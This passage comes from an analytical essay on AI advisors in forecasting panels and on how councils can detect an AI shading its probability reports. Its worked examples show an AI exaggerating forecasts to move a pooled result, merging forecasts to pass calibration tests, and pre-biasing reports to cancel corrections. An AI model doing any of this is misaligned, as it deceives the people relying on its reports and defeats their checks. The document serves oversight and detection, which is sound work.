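Research on voting comes close to testing a panel. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) built 600 small elections in which a model would know its true preferences and the other four ballots. In half of them, the model could get a better result by misreporting. They calculated the result of every possible ballot, so they can distinguish a model that votes honestly from one that tries to manipulate the election and fails. So far they report only baselines for judging models. For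 example, a voter who picks a ballot at random finds a misreport that improves the result 22% of the time when one exists. The elections use five rules for choosing among candidates, none of which averages numbers or takes their median.

None of these experiments puts a model on a panel that pools numerical forecasts. In a simple test using the flood panel, researchers could show a model the eight human reports, ask it to bring the pooled forecast as close as possible to its own belief of 0.40, and vary only the pooling rule. A model that applies the rules correctly would report 0.85 under the mean and would gain nothing by moving from 0.40 under the median. To test whether it would misreport without being asked, they could then remove the instruction, mention only that the model's developer will bid for the barrier, and ask for a probability.

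## Influence on the human experts before they report

So far the human experts have either ignored the AI's number or tried to offset it. In practice they may see it before they submit their own forecasts and treat it as evidence. The AI then affects the pooled forecast through their reports as well as through its own.

### The AI's effective weight

Suppose each human moves a share *s* of the way from their own forecast to the AI's. If *s* is 0.2, a hydrologist who would have reported 0.30 reports 0.32 after seeing the AI's 0.40, or 0.44 after seeing a 1. The AI's effective weight is how far the pooled forecast moves for each unit of change in the AI's report. In an equal-weight mean of *n* reports, it is

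1/*n* + *s*(*n* − 1)/*n*

The AI's own report contributes 1/*n* to its effective weight, and the humans who move towards that report contribute the rest. On the flood panel, the effective weight rises from 0.11 to 0.29 if *s* is 0.2. The mean is then 0.36 if the AI honestly reports 0.40, and 0.53 if it reports 1.

Adding more humans no longer dilutes the AI's influence much. On a panel of ninety, its effective weight would be 0.21, and on a panel of any size it would be more than *s*. Leaving the AI's report out of the average doesn't remove its influence either. After seeing the AI report 1, the eight humans would average 0.475, compared with 0.344 if they had never seen the report.

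The AI can also reach its target forecast with a smaller lie. The belief-driven AI, for example, can bring the mean to its own belief of 0.40 by reporting 0.54 instead of 0.85. Payments for accuracy limit the AI less, because the distortion that remains grows with the square of its weight. The Brier penalty that limited the construction firm's AI to a shift of 0.012 would now allow a shift of 0.083.

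### Why the median stops protecting the council

When the AI reports 1 instead of 0.40, the median rises from 0.36 to 0.48. If the human reports were fixed, it would have stayed at 0.35. The median on this panel always lies between the two middle human reports, but those reports rise from 0.32 and 0.36 when the humans see 0.40 to 0.44 and 0.48 when they see 1.

The same thing happens under the mean and the trimmed mean. Let *r* be the AI's report and *F* the forecast the rule would have given if nobody had seen it. Each human forecast *h* becomes (1 − *s*)*h* + *sr*, and the AI's own report can be written the same way, as (1 − *s*)*r* + *sr*. All nine reports have therefore shrunk by the same factor and shifted by the same amount, so

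pooled forecast = (1 − *s*)*F* + *sr*

A robust pooling rule limits how far the AI can move *F*, but it does nothing about *sr*.

| Share *s* | AI's effective weight in the mean | Honest forecast, all three rules | Mean if AI reports 1 | Trimmed mean if AI reports 1 | Median if AI reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.350 | 0.417 | 0.364 | 0.350 |
| 0.2 | 0.289 | 0.360 | 0.533 | 0.491 | 0.480 |
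| 0.4 | 0.467 | 0.370 | 0.650 | 0.619 | 0.610 |
| 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.375 | 0.708 | 0.682 | 0.675 |

The median also stops being strategyproof, because that guarantee assumes the AI's report doesn't change the others. When *s* is 0.2, the belief-driven AI can bring the median to 0.40 by reporting 0.60, whereas an honest report leaves it at 0.36.

The AI shifts the median much less when a few people copy it than when the whole panel moves part of the way towards it. Suppose two of the eight humans copy the AI and six ignore it, so the average *s* is 0.25. If the AI reports 1, the median ends up between 0.35 and 0.45, depending on which two copy. If all eight instead move a quarter of the way, the median reaches 0.51. But once four humans copy the AI, the median equals the AI's report.

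### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists have measured *s* for decades under the name "weight of advice". They ask people for an estimate, show them an advisor's estimate and let them revise. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combines 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way to the advisor's estimate when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. An *s* of 0.2 is therefore a cautious assumption.

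People seem to give AI advice about as much weight as a human expert's. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) asked 69 students to forecast figures for a fictional city, such as the number of applications for a grant, and then showed them advice the researchers had written beforehand. The average participant moved 38% of the way to a forecast labelled as coming from the city's own AI, 41% for one labelled as coming from a personal AI assistant and 44% for one labelled as coming from a human expert. A second method, which counts cases more heavily when the advice is far from the person's first forecast, gave higher figures of 55–65%. This is worrying for a council because an exaggerated report is likely to be far from the humans' first forecasts. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the students had good reason to rely on advice about a city they didn't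 know.

Evidence on experts is mixed. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarizes experiments by Jennifer Logg and colleagues in which lay people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, while experts often disregarded the algorithm's advice. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists making estimates from tissue samples with AI help gave the AI's figure a weight of about 0.5, whether it would improve or worsen their own estimate. They relied on it more under time pressure. The pathologists are a closer match for hydrologists than Logg's lay participants are, because they made numerical judgments in their own field.

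An average *s* can also hide large differences between people. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 42 people in Berkeley forecast prediction-market questions with access to a language model. Ming judged afterwards that 24 had largely adopted the model's answer, nine had used the model to check a guess they had already made, and nine had worked through the question with it. If a panel had the same proportions, four or five of its eight humans would copy the AI, which is enough for the AI to set the median by itself.

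Paying people for accuracy doesn't necessarily make them more careful with AI advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to wrong advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points, and higher stakes made no detectable difference. The advice also made people more confident.

People can trust an advisor without following its advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that people rated AI advisors as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones. But those who talked to an AI donated no differently from those who talked to a human or received no advice. Donations depend largely on what people value, so this result may be weak evidence about forecasts.

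### An assistant that gives bad advice

The best evidence on forecasting comes from *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), in which 991 people were asked to forecast six quantities, including a stock index and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. One group had an assistant instructed to follow the practices of superforecasters. Another had the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

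When asked directly, the bad assistant overshot on all six questions, by between 13% and 471%. The good assistant's forecasts ranged from 55% too low to 20% too high. Both assistants still made people more accurate. Compared with the control group, average error fell by 24% with the good assistant and 28% with the bad one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, had a large effect on these results. Many participants may have given Bitcoin's price instead, which is a far smaller number, and the bad assistant's high forecasts seem to have steered people away from that mistake. Without this question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the bad one by 29%.

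The pooled forecasts matter more for the council. Without the Bitcoin question, the error of the median forecast was 0.15 in the control group (in units of the control group's spread), 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the bad one. So the bad assistant made individual forecasts better but their median much worse. It probably kept some people from making wild guesses, which have little effect on a median anyway, while pulling everyone else in the same direction, which is the effect the *sr* term represents. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study by Fügener and colleagues, which similarly found that AI advice can improve individual accuracy while harming the crowd's.

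Schoenegger and colleagues decided to drop the Bitcoin question only after seeing the data. When it is included, the group with the bad assistant had the most accurate medians of any group. They draw no firm conclusion about pooled forecasts. Their bad assistant was also only careless, while an AI with a stake in the result would choose the direction of its error.

An AI that argues for wrong answers can mislead people. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatted with people taking a paid quiz that included forecasting questions. People who worked alone got 70% of answers right, compared with 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding, shifted accuracy less in both directions.

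Claude's influence fell as the quiz went on, but only when it argued for wrong answers. People who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice less often afterwards. Hydrologists may similarly learn to distrust an AI that gets familiar questions wrong. An AI that answers those questions honestly and exaggerates only about the flood barrier would give them no such reason for distrust.

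### Elite forecasters

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs that language models had already influenced forecasters on Metaculus. He compared the community prediction shortly before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with the one three months later, on 179 questions that were open at the launch. The predictions moved towards the numbers that language models give for the same questions, but they also moved towards the truth, as one would expect when news comes in. After allowing for that, the community had moved only 2.3% of the way to the models' numbers, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36).

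This result is compatible with anything from no influence to a shift of about 7%, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Spiro also notes that Metaculus's median would not reveal whether a minority of users had copied a model. A more basic problem is that the models in the study date from long after early 2023, so nobody could have consulted them then. The finding is weak evidence about forecasters in late 2026, many of whom use AI routinely.

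Spiro's other main result is more worrying for a council. Across 568 questions, the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. If the eight humans each consult a different chatbot at home, their forecasts will probably all shift in much the same direction, even if the council keeps its own AI's forecast secret.

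### Deliberation and conformity

A council might hope that discussion would expose an exaggerated number, and discussion does help some groups of models. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), three models forecast 202 questions, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and then revised their own forecasts. When the models came from different companies and had the same information, the logarithmic score of their median forecast improved by about 4%. Three copies of one model did not improve, and may have become slightly worse.

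Hearing both sides seems to help people judge claims more accurately. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two claims about an unfamiliar technology was true, before and after they read a debate between two AIs. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after the debate, but didn't improve when a single AI argued for one claim. The single AI may still have persuaded people, because it argued for the true claim in some sessions and the false one in others, and the effects could have cancelled out. A weighted vote among several human judges who had read the debate did best, raising accuracy from 46% to 65%.

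Deliberation can also lead people who are right to change their minds. In panels of similar judges, Carro and colleagues found that a correct minority gave up its answer more often than a mistaken minority corrected itself, even when the correct judges were more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. On the flood panel, an engineer who knew about a crack in the wall could be in the correct minority.

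Models conform as well, which matters if AIs hold several of the seats. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, gave one model the opinions of five others before it answered a question. Some of the five had instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two of these adversaries, but their accuracy collapsed when there were three. Accuracy also fell further when the adversaries were more capable or made longer arguments. These were fairly old models, and today's may be harder to sway. If today's models behave similarly, *s* rises with the number of advisors that agree rather than staying constant, so a supplier that enters one AI under three names gains more influence than the two extra reports alone would give it.

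### When to show the AI's number

The simplest protection is to collect all nine reports sealed and pool them without a second round. This limits the AI's influence to the direct effect of its own report, but the humans then learn nothing from the AI. If the AI has found a crack and honestly reports 0.85, letting the humans see that number and move a fifth of the way toward it raises the mean from 0.40 to 0.49 and the median from 0.35 to 0.45. Any *s* above zero lets false reports influence the humans as well as true ones.

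Alternatively, the council can collect independent human forecasts first, then reveal the AI's number and invite revisions. The order seems to affect how much the AI influences people. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of user reviews swayed people most when they came before the reviews, and often caused no revision when they came after. But people can still be swayed after writing down a forecast. The participants in the weight-of-advice experiments had all done so, and they moved a third to a half of the way toward the advice.

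The main benefit of two rounds is that the council keeps the experts' forecasts from before and after they see the AI's report. If the human average rises from 0.344 to 0.475 after the AI reports 1, the council can see the increase and ask each expert what they learned that justifies it. The revised reports may contain more knowledge, but they are no longer eight independent judgments, and an average that also includes the AI's report counts the AI's opinion several times. The council should also collect the AI's report before the AI sees the human ones.

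Even a well-meaning AI has a reason to misreport when experts revise their forecasts in response to its own. If it expects a hydrologist at 0.30 to move only a fifth of the way toward its number, it has to report 0.80 to bring them to 0.40. Liu and Sinchaisri tested a related kind of helpful distortion, in which one advisor's number deliberately offset the error in another's. People's average error fell from 30.3 to 24.9, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. An AI that did this on the flood panel might improve the hydrologist's forecast, but the council could no longer learn from the AI's report what it believed.

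The council could instead show the humans the AI's reasons and withhold its number, so that they have no figure to copy or drift towards. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes research in which people engaged more deeply with an AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation. But the panel would lose the AI's overall weighing of the evidence, which may be what it does best. Ming tested an extreme version on a separate group of 30 people, using a model that asked questions and never gave answers. The people who would otherwise have copied did no better than people working without AI, and nearly everyone disliked using the model.

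A compromise is to tell the experts only whether the AI puts the probability above or below 50%. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had 377 people estimate the probability that someone in a photograph was over 21, then told them only whether an AI thought "over" or "under" was more likely. On average, their estimates moved 0.07 towards the AI's answer. If all eight humans on the flood panel moved that far, its mean would shift by about 0.06. The AI can't exaggerate this kind of answer by degrees, but the answer also carries little information, since beliefs of 0.40 and 0.01 produce the same one. People moved furthest when the AI contradicted a confident belief, so a false answer would most affect experts who were sure of the opposite.

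Reasons can mislead too, as the quiz experiment showed, because an AI with a stake can choose which evidence to mention. One remedy is to ask the AI for the evidence for and against each outcome, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) calls "Evaluative AI". The humans would still have to check that evidence, and in one study the paper cites, people opened the sources an AI listed only 22–28% of the time. On a flood panel, the council could assign someone to do the checking, since an engineer can look for a crack in the wall this week but can't inspect a probability of 0.85.

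## Detecting shading from resolved forecasts and reporting patterns

The council can test the AI's calibration by comparing its reports on resolved questions with what happened. If events to which it gave about 0.50 occur only 40% of the time, those reports were about 0.10 too high on average. The test requires many resolved questions, and an AI that chooses carefully where to misreport can pass it.

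### How many questions the test needs

Suppose each event has a true probability of about 0.40 and the AI adds *d* to its belief each time. The council records each outcome as 1 or 0 and subtracts it from the AI's report. The average of these gaps is a noisy estimate of *d*. A single outcome has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the average over *n* independent questions has a standard error of √(0.24/*n*).

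A two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the alarm to go off 80% of the time, *d* has to be a further 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in all. Squaring 2.80 gives 7.84, so

*n* = 7.84 × 0.24/*d*²

| Average shading | Questions needed | Shift in the panel's mean | Shift if the AI has triple weight | Shift if humans move a fifth of the way to the AI |
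|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4,700 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 750 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 0.10 | 190 | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| 0.20 | 47 | 0.022 | 0.055 | 0.058 |
| 0.45 | about 10 | 0.050 | 0.123 | 0.130 |

The last row is the belief-driven AI that reports 0.85 instead of 0.40, though the formula is only rough for so few questions. On an equally weighted panel that uses the mean, shading that takes hundreds of questions to detect does little harm. Such shading matters more on the split panel, where the median follows the AI's report anywhere between 0.20 and 0.80. There, shading of 0.10 moves the forecast by the full 0.10, and the council still needs about 190 questions to detect it.

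A council that resolves 20 questions a year would need more than nine years to collect 190, and the supplier would have replaced the model several times by then. The questions also have to be independent, because twenty forecasts about one river in one wet winter contain much less information than twenty unrelated ones.

Comparing the AI's forecasts with market prices instead of outcomes reduces noise. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) did this for forecasts of Russian territorial gains because only 3 of 65 such markets resolved "yes", too few for a calibration test to reliably detect an average error smaller than about 7 percentage points. The prices had a 0.83 correlation with outcomes but were 3.5 percentage points too high on average, so a perfectly accurate AI would seem to understate the risk when compared with them.

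### Why a good record proves little

A strategic advisor can misreport only on questions where it has a stake. Suppose the construction firm's AI answers 99 routine questions honestly and exaggerates by 0.45 on the flood barrier. Its average shading is 0.0045, and the council would need a record of about 93,000 such questions to detect it.

An AI can also steer decisions while remaining perfectly calibrated. Suppose the council relies on the AI alone for advice on twenty walls and builds a barrier wherever the forecast is at least one in three. The AI believes the risk is 0.20 at ten of the walls and 0.50 at the other ten, so honest reports would lead to ten barriers. If it instead reports 0.35 for all twenty, the council builds twenty barriers, and the river should overtop about seven of the walls, as forecast.

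*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) shows that, in the long run, an expert who knows the true probabilities can merge high and low forecasts and still pass a calibration test, as long as each merged forecast matches the average of the probabilities behind it. In the paper's example, each day's weather has an 80% chance of matching the previous day's. A forecaster who honestly says 80% or 20% passes over ten days, and so does one who says 60% or 40%. A third, who says 100% or 0%, fails because it rains on only four of the five days given a 100% chance of rain. The result holds only if the expert cares enough about failing the test.

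A proper scoring rule penalizes merging. Reporting 0.35 for every wall adds 0.0225 per question to the AI's expected Brier penalty. But to detect the difference reliably, the council needs about 290 questions and the score of an honest expert who knows as much as the AI.

Passing a calibration test doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that anyone can pass one in the long run, whatever the outcomes, by randomizing their forecasts in a suitable way. *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) concludes that a test open to this kind of manipulation has essentially no power to reject a strategic expert.

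### Comparing questions with and without a stake

The council can do better by listing in advance the questions on which the AI's supplier stands to gain, and in which direction, then comparing the AI's average error on those questions with its average error on the rest. This comparison cancels any bias that affects all questions equally.

Language models often have such biases. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the probability that a plan in a made-up scenario would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. The two answers added up to more than 100% for 14 models, by an average of 4 to 17 percentage points, and to less than 100% for the other two, by an average of 5 and 8 points. Cho and Koshiyama interpret an excess as optimism, although overrating the chance of failure would also produce one. The models had nothing to gain in these scenarios, so an average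 error of several points isn't proof of shading.

The split test needs more data because outcomes are noisy in both groups. To detect shading of 0.10, the council needs about 380 questions where the AI has a stake and as many where it doesn't. If the AI's record without a stake is very long, about 190 questions with a stake are enough. The council needs far fewer if it compares the AI's reports with the human average instead of with outcomes, about 16 of each kind if the gap between the two normally has a standard deviation of 0.10. This comparison can show that the AI departs from the humans when it has a stake, but not which of them is right.

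The AI's forecasts may differ from the human forecasters' for honest reasons. A construction firm's AI may have better information about old walls than the hydrologists, or the firm's documents may have made it too pessimistic about such walls. If it has better information, its forecasts will fit the outcomes better than the humans'. Honest pessimism is harder to distinguish from shading because it produces errors in the same direction and on the same questions.

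Duchin and Lee (2026), in *Forecasting in a Polarized World*, faced a similar problem with stock analysts. They used voter registrations to compare analysts who shared a chief executive's party with analysts who didn't, when both covered the same company at the same time. They also compared each analyst's forecasts across companies. Analysts from the opposing party forecast earnings 9–10% lower, and their errors were 12–15% larger. Lasting differences between companies can't explain the gap, because analysts became more pessimistic when a company appointed a chief executive from the party opposing theirs, and the previous chief executive's party made no difference.

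Even this careful design doesn't show that the analysts misreported their beliefs. Duchin and Lee's study of earnings calls suggests that analysts interpret executives' statements through their own politics, without needing to know the executive's party. The council could do somewhat better if the AI's stake changed. If the construction firm withdrew from the bidding, an AI that was pessimistic about old walls would keep reporting high numbers, while one that was shading its reports because of the contract would stop, provided it knew about the withdrawal.

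### Direction of interest and pivotal reports

Researchers have run similar comparisons on the Federal Open Market Committee, whose members set US interest rates and submit economic forecasts. Schultefrankenfeld (2017), in *Appropriate Monetary Policy and Forecast Disagreement at the FOMC*, found that members who voted for a higher rate than the majority also forecast higher inflation and lower unemployment. Shading would produce this pattern, but so would honest forecasting, because anyone who expects high inflation has good reason to want higher rates. A similar match between forecasts and preferences would be better evidence of shading by the construction firm's AI, since the firm wants the contract whatever the AI believes about the river.

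Voting rights on the committee rotate among most of the regional Federal Reserve presidents, so researchers can also compare members who have a vote with those who don't. In *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC*, Tillmann (2011) found that non-voters who favoured tighter policy predicted higher inflation than the consensus, while those who favoured looser policy predicted lower inflation. He takes this as a sign that non-voters use their forecasts to influence the discussion. In *Regional, individual and political determinants of FOMC members' key macroeconomic forecasts*, Eichler and Lähner found a regional bias in the presidents' forecasts that was stronger among non-voters and in the year before a president's election. Honest local knowledge could explain a regional bias, but it less easily explains why the bias grows before elections.

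The council could compare the AI's errors when it is pivotal, meaning that its report can change the result, with its errors when it is not. Before each question, the council would draw lots to decide whether the AI's report will count, and tell the AI the outcome. Because the lots assign questions at random, larger errors when the report counts would mean that the AI is responding to the pool. The council should keep the uncounted reports sealed, because otherwise the AI has the same reason to exaggerate as a committee member without a vote.

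### Overshooting the consensus

A belief-driven AI exaggerates upwards when the humans forecast below its belief and downwards when they forecast above it. Its errors can therefore average zero even if every report is false. Economists look for such exaggeration with a test that Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati published in 2006. Rülke and Tillmann (2010), in *Do FOMC Members Herd?*, explain how the test works for quantities such as inflation.

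The statistic *S* is the average of two shares. The first is the share of forecasts above the other forecasters' average that turned out too high, and the second is the share of forecasts below that average that turned out too low. An honest forecast should be too high as often as it is too low, so *S* should be about 0.5. It is below 0.5 for forecasters who herd, or edge towards the consensus, and above 0.5 for those who exaggerate their differences from it. Averaging the two shares protects the test against surprises that affect everyone. Unexpectedly low inflation, for example, raises the first share and lowers the second.

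Rülke and Tillmann applied the test to committee forecasts from 1992 to 1998. For inflation, *S* was between 0.61 and 0.65, depending on the forecast horizon, which points to exaggeration. For growth it was 0.53, close enough to 0.5 to be chance. For inflation, *S* was 0.64 among non-voters and 0.57 among voters. Only the non-voters' figure was clearly above 0.5, but the difference between the two groups could easily be chance.

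The test needs adapting for yes-or-no questions, because an outcome of 0 or 1 is always beyond the reported probability. The council can subtract the outcome from the AI's report, reverse the sign whenever the report was below the human average, and average the results. A positive average means the AI tends to overshoot. The earlier formula still applies, so detecting an average overshoot of 0.10 takes about 190 questions.

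Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, shows why such tests can give false alarms. If a forecaster gives private information the right weight, the forecast will differ from the consensus, but its errors will be unrelated to how high or low it was. If the forecast also contains random noise with variance *σ*², the covariance between the error (outcome minus forecast) and the forecast is −*σ*². High forecasts then tend to be too high and low ones too low, as if the forecaster were exaggerating. The test can therefore distinguish exaggeration from well-used private information, but not from honest noise, which here includes giving one's own evidence too much weight or holding a fixed view about the long run.

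Clements applied tests of this kind to US forecasts of growth and inflation from 1981 to 2013 and found little sign of herding in either direction. Results can also depend on the test. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, studied forecasts for nine currencies between 1995 and 2024. A test based on how forecasters revised their numbers suggested herding in 86% of cases, but in only 44% when it used the previous consensus instead of the current one. Tests based on forecast errors pointed more often to exaggeration. Allayioti and Garratt attribute most of the differences between forecasters to noise and differing views.

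One advantage of an AI advisor is that a council can average several runs to remove some of the noise, but averaging won't remove a fixed fault such as overconfidence.

### Bunching at the point where influence ends

Under some pooling rules, manipulated reports should cluster at a predictable point. LIBOR's 16-bank dollar panel dropped the four lowest and four highest quotes, so a bank that wanted a lower rate could push it down only until its own quote reached the fourth-lowest of the other fifteen. Going lower had no further effect on the rate but made the lie larger and easier to detect. Youle (2014), in *Essays on Libor Manipulation*, therefore predicted that manipulated quotes would bunch at this point, with unusually few just below it.

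Honest quotes may also lie close together, so as a benchmark, Youle used a statistical model to predict each bank's quote from all the banks' earlier quotes. The model allows for the fact that similar banks should have similar borrowing costs. But there is no reason to expect an honest bank's costs to follow those of whichever bank is fourth-lowest that day.

For three-month dollar quotes between January 2005 and July 2007, the model predicted that 14.1% would fall within one basis point below the fourth-lowest quote. Only 6.7% did, and many of the others were at the fourth-lowest quote or just above it. Over the whole period to January 2011, the predicted share was 10.5% and the actual share was 7.1%. In the last fifteen months there was no gap within one basis point, but Youle still found one within half a basis point.

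The bunching is also evidence that banks were trying to move the rate itself. A bank protecting its reputation would want to look no worse than other banks, but it wouldn't care exactly where the rule starts dropping quotes. Youle found signs of manipulation among almost all the banks, whereas the messages published by regulators suggested that only a few traders were misbehaving occasionally.

The test is much weaker as evidence against a single bank. In Youle's simulations, it flagged a manipulating bank in 29–60% of samples and an honest one in 10–29%. An honest bank whose quote is at the cut-off looks like a manipulator because manipulators move their quotes to match it. The test also has to pool quotes over many days, so it can't show that a particular quote was false. Eisl and colleagues think it is virtually impossible to prove a specific manipulation from the quotes alone, and note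 that the prosecutions relied on emails and phone calls. The British regulator compared about 100 trader requests at Barclays with the bank's quotes and found that about 70% of the quotes were consistent with the requests.

An AI on the flood panel could leave the same trace. With the moderate Brier penalty from earlier, an AI that wants a higher forecast under the trimmed mean reports exactly 0.50, the highest human report. Under the median, an AI that wants a lower forecast reports exactly 0.30, the lower of the two middle human reports. Suppose an honest AI would report within 0.01 of such a point on 5% of questions, and this one does so on 30% of the questions where it has a stake. The council could detect the difference with about 13 questions, without waiting for any of them to resolve.

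This works only if the AI knows the human reports and would lose something by exaggerating further. The plain mean has no point beyond which more exaggeration stops moving the forecast.

### Correcting the reports

If the AI's reports are too high on average, the council can subtract the estimated bias. An estimate from *n* questions has a variance of 0.24/*n*, so subtracting it replaces the squared error from a bias of *d*, which is *d*², with one that averages 0.24/*n*. The correction therefore improves the AI's reports, on average, once *n* exceeds 0.24/*d*², which is 24 questions for a bias of 0.10 and 96 for a bias of 0.05. This is about an eighth of the number needed to detect the bias reliably, so the council can reasonably correct the reports before it has enough evidence to accuse the AI of shading them.

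Subtraction works best against a steady bias, such as the one models added in the cheap-talk experiment, but a new version of the model may have a different bias. When Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants, the sum of the two answers rose by 15 to 41 percentage points in all four Llama models and fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models. Warning a model about its optimism removed only about a third of the bias in the one model they tested this way, so a warning isn't a substitute for measuring the bias.

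As in cheap talk, a strategic advisor can cancel a correction it expects by exaggerating more. An AI that wants a high forecast for the barrier could also understate its earlier forecasts by 0.10, so that the council learns to add 0.10 to everything the AI reports. This would add only 0.01 per question to the AI's Brier penalty.

Lowering the AI's weight is harder to get around. If the AI counts half as much as one human, it would have to report 1.30 to bring the mean to 0.40. The highest it can report is 1, which brings the mean to 0.382. The council loses some accuracy if the AI was honest, but it limits how far misreporting can move the forecast without having to know the direction in which the AI shades its reports.

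Without a formal rule, the council's members may not discount a suspect report. Duchin and Lee found no sign that investors reacted less to forecasts from politically opposed analysts, even though those forecasts were less accurate.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

All tests against outcomes are weaker when the forecast affects what happens. A flood forecast can't raise the river, but a published forecast that insurers will abandon the riverside district may lead them to do so. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses a simple formula for this. If the probability would otherwise be *p* and the forecaster reports *r*, it becomes

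*αr* + (1 − *α*)*p*

where *α* measures the forecast's influence. Suppose *p* is 0.40, *α* is 0.5, and the council publishes the AI's forecast alone. If the AI reports 0.60, the probability rises to 0.50, so the outcomes show an error of 0.10 when the AI exaggerated by 0.20. Halving the visible error means that the council needs about four times as many questions to find it. If *α* is 1, every forecast is correct.

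*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a prediction a fixed point if it still matches the expert's belief after the expert has made it. Some questions have more than one fixed point. Suppose the probability that insurers leave is 0.90 if the forecast is above 0.50 and 0.10 otherwise. Forecasts of 0.90 and 0.10 are then both correct. An AI working for a developer who wants cheap land could report 0.90 on every such question and have a perfect calibration record.

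Even an AI with no stake in the outcome may misreport, because it may score better by making the outcome more predictable. In the example with *α* at 0.5, an honest report of 0.40 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24. A report of zero lowers both the true probability and the expected penalty to 0.20. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point if the forecast's influence is limited. This is impossible with more than two outcomes.

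Other forecasts prevent what they predict. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose social distancing, which prevents those cases. They suggest asking for a separate forecast for each action the decision maker might take. If the forecast affects the outcome only through that action, each question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the forecast. The council could ask how likely serious flood damage is with the barrier and how likely it is without it.

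The council will then see only one of the two outcomes. If the construction firm's AI reports a 0.90 chance of damage without the barrier and the council builds it, no later event can show that the 0.90 was false. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to produce correct forecasts even when the forecasts are conditional, like this one. A council with many similar walls could randomly choose a few to leave as they are and score the AI on those, but this would leave the people behind them unprotected.

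## Detecting shading before the outcome is known

The council may have to wait ten years to test the flood forecast's calibration, and it will have decided about the barrier long before then. Until then, it can compare the AI's answers with one another or with the other experts' answers, or examine the model's internals.

### Asking the same question under different stakes

A hydrologist who said 0.30 last week remembers it and will probably repeat it. An AI in a fresh session usually has no record of earlier sessions, so the council can ask it about the flood a hundred times and change one detail of the prompt between sessions. For example, every session could show the AI all eight human reports and differ only in how the prompt says its answer will be used.

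| What the council tells the AI | Honest AI | Belief-driven AI | Construction firm's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will use the answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The answer enters a mean with all eight humans | 0.40 | 0.85 | 1 |
| The answer enters a median with all eight humans | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| The answer enters a mean with the four lowest humans | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1 |
| The answer enters a mean with the four highest humans | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 |

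The last two rows give the clearest test for a belief-driven AI. The AI has the same evidence in both sessions, so an honest one has no reason to change its answer, while a belief-driven one lowers its report from 0.95 to 0.30. The median row is less informative because any report of 0.35 or higher gives both strategic AIs the same result.

These numbers are predictions from the theory. Researchers have varied a model's stakes and the pressure on it, but the experiments described here didn't vary the pooling rule. In the cheap-talk game, Hasani Balyani and colleagues changed the stated bias, and the models' reports shifted with it. *The MASK Benchmark* comes closest to a general method. It asks a model about the same fact both neutrally and under pressure, and adds two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers disagree, the model is treated as having no belief, and its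 answer under pressure isn't counted as a lie. Ten well-known models from early 2025 lied in 27–63% of cases. But the questions were mostly about settled facts, and a model's belief about a settled fact is easier to determine than the probability it assigns to an uncertain outcome.

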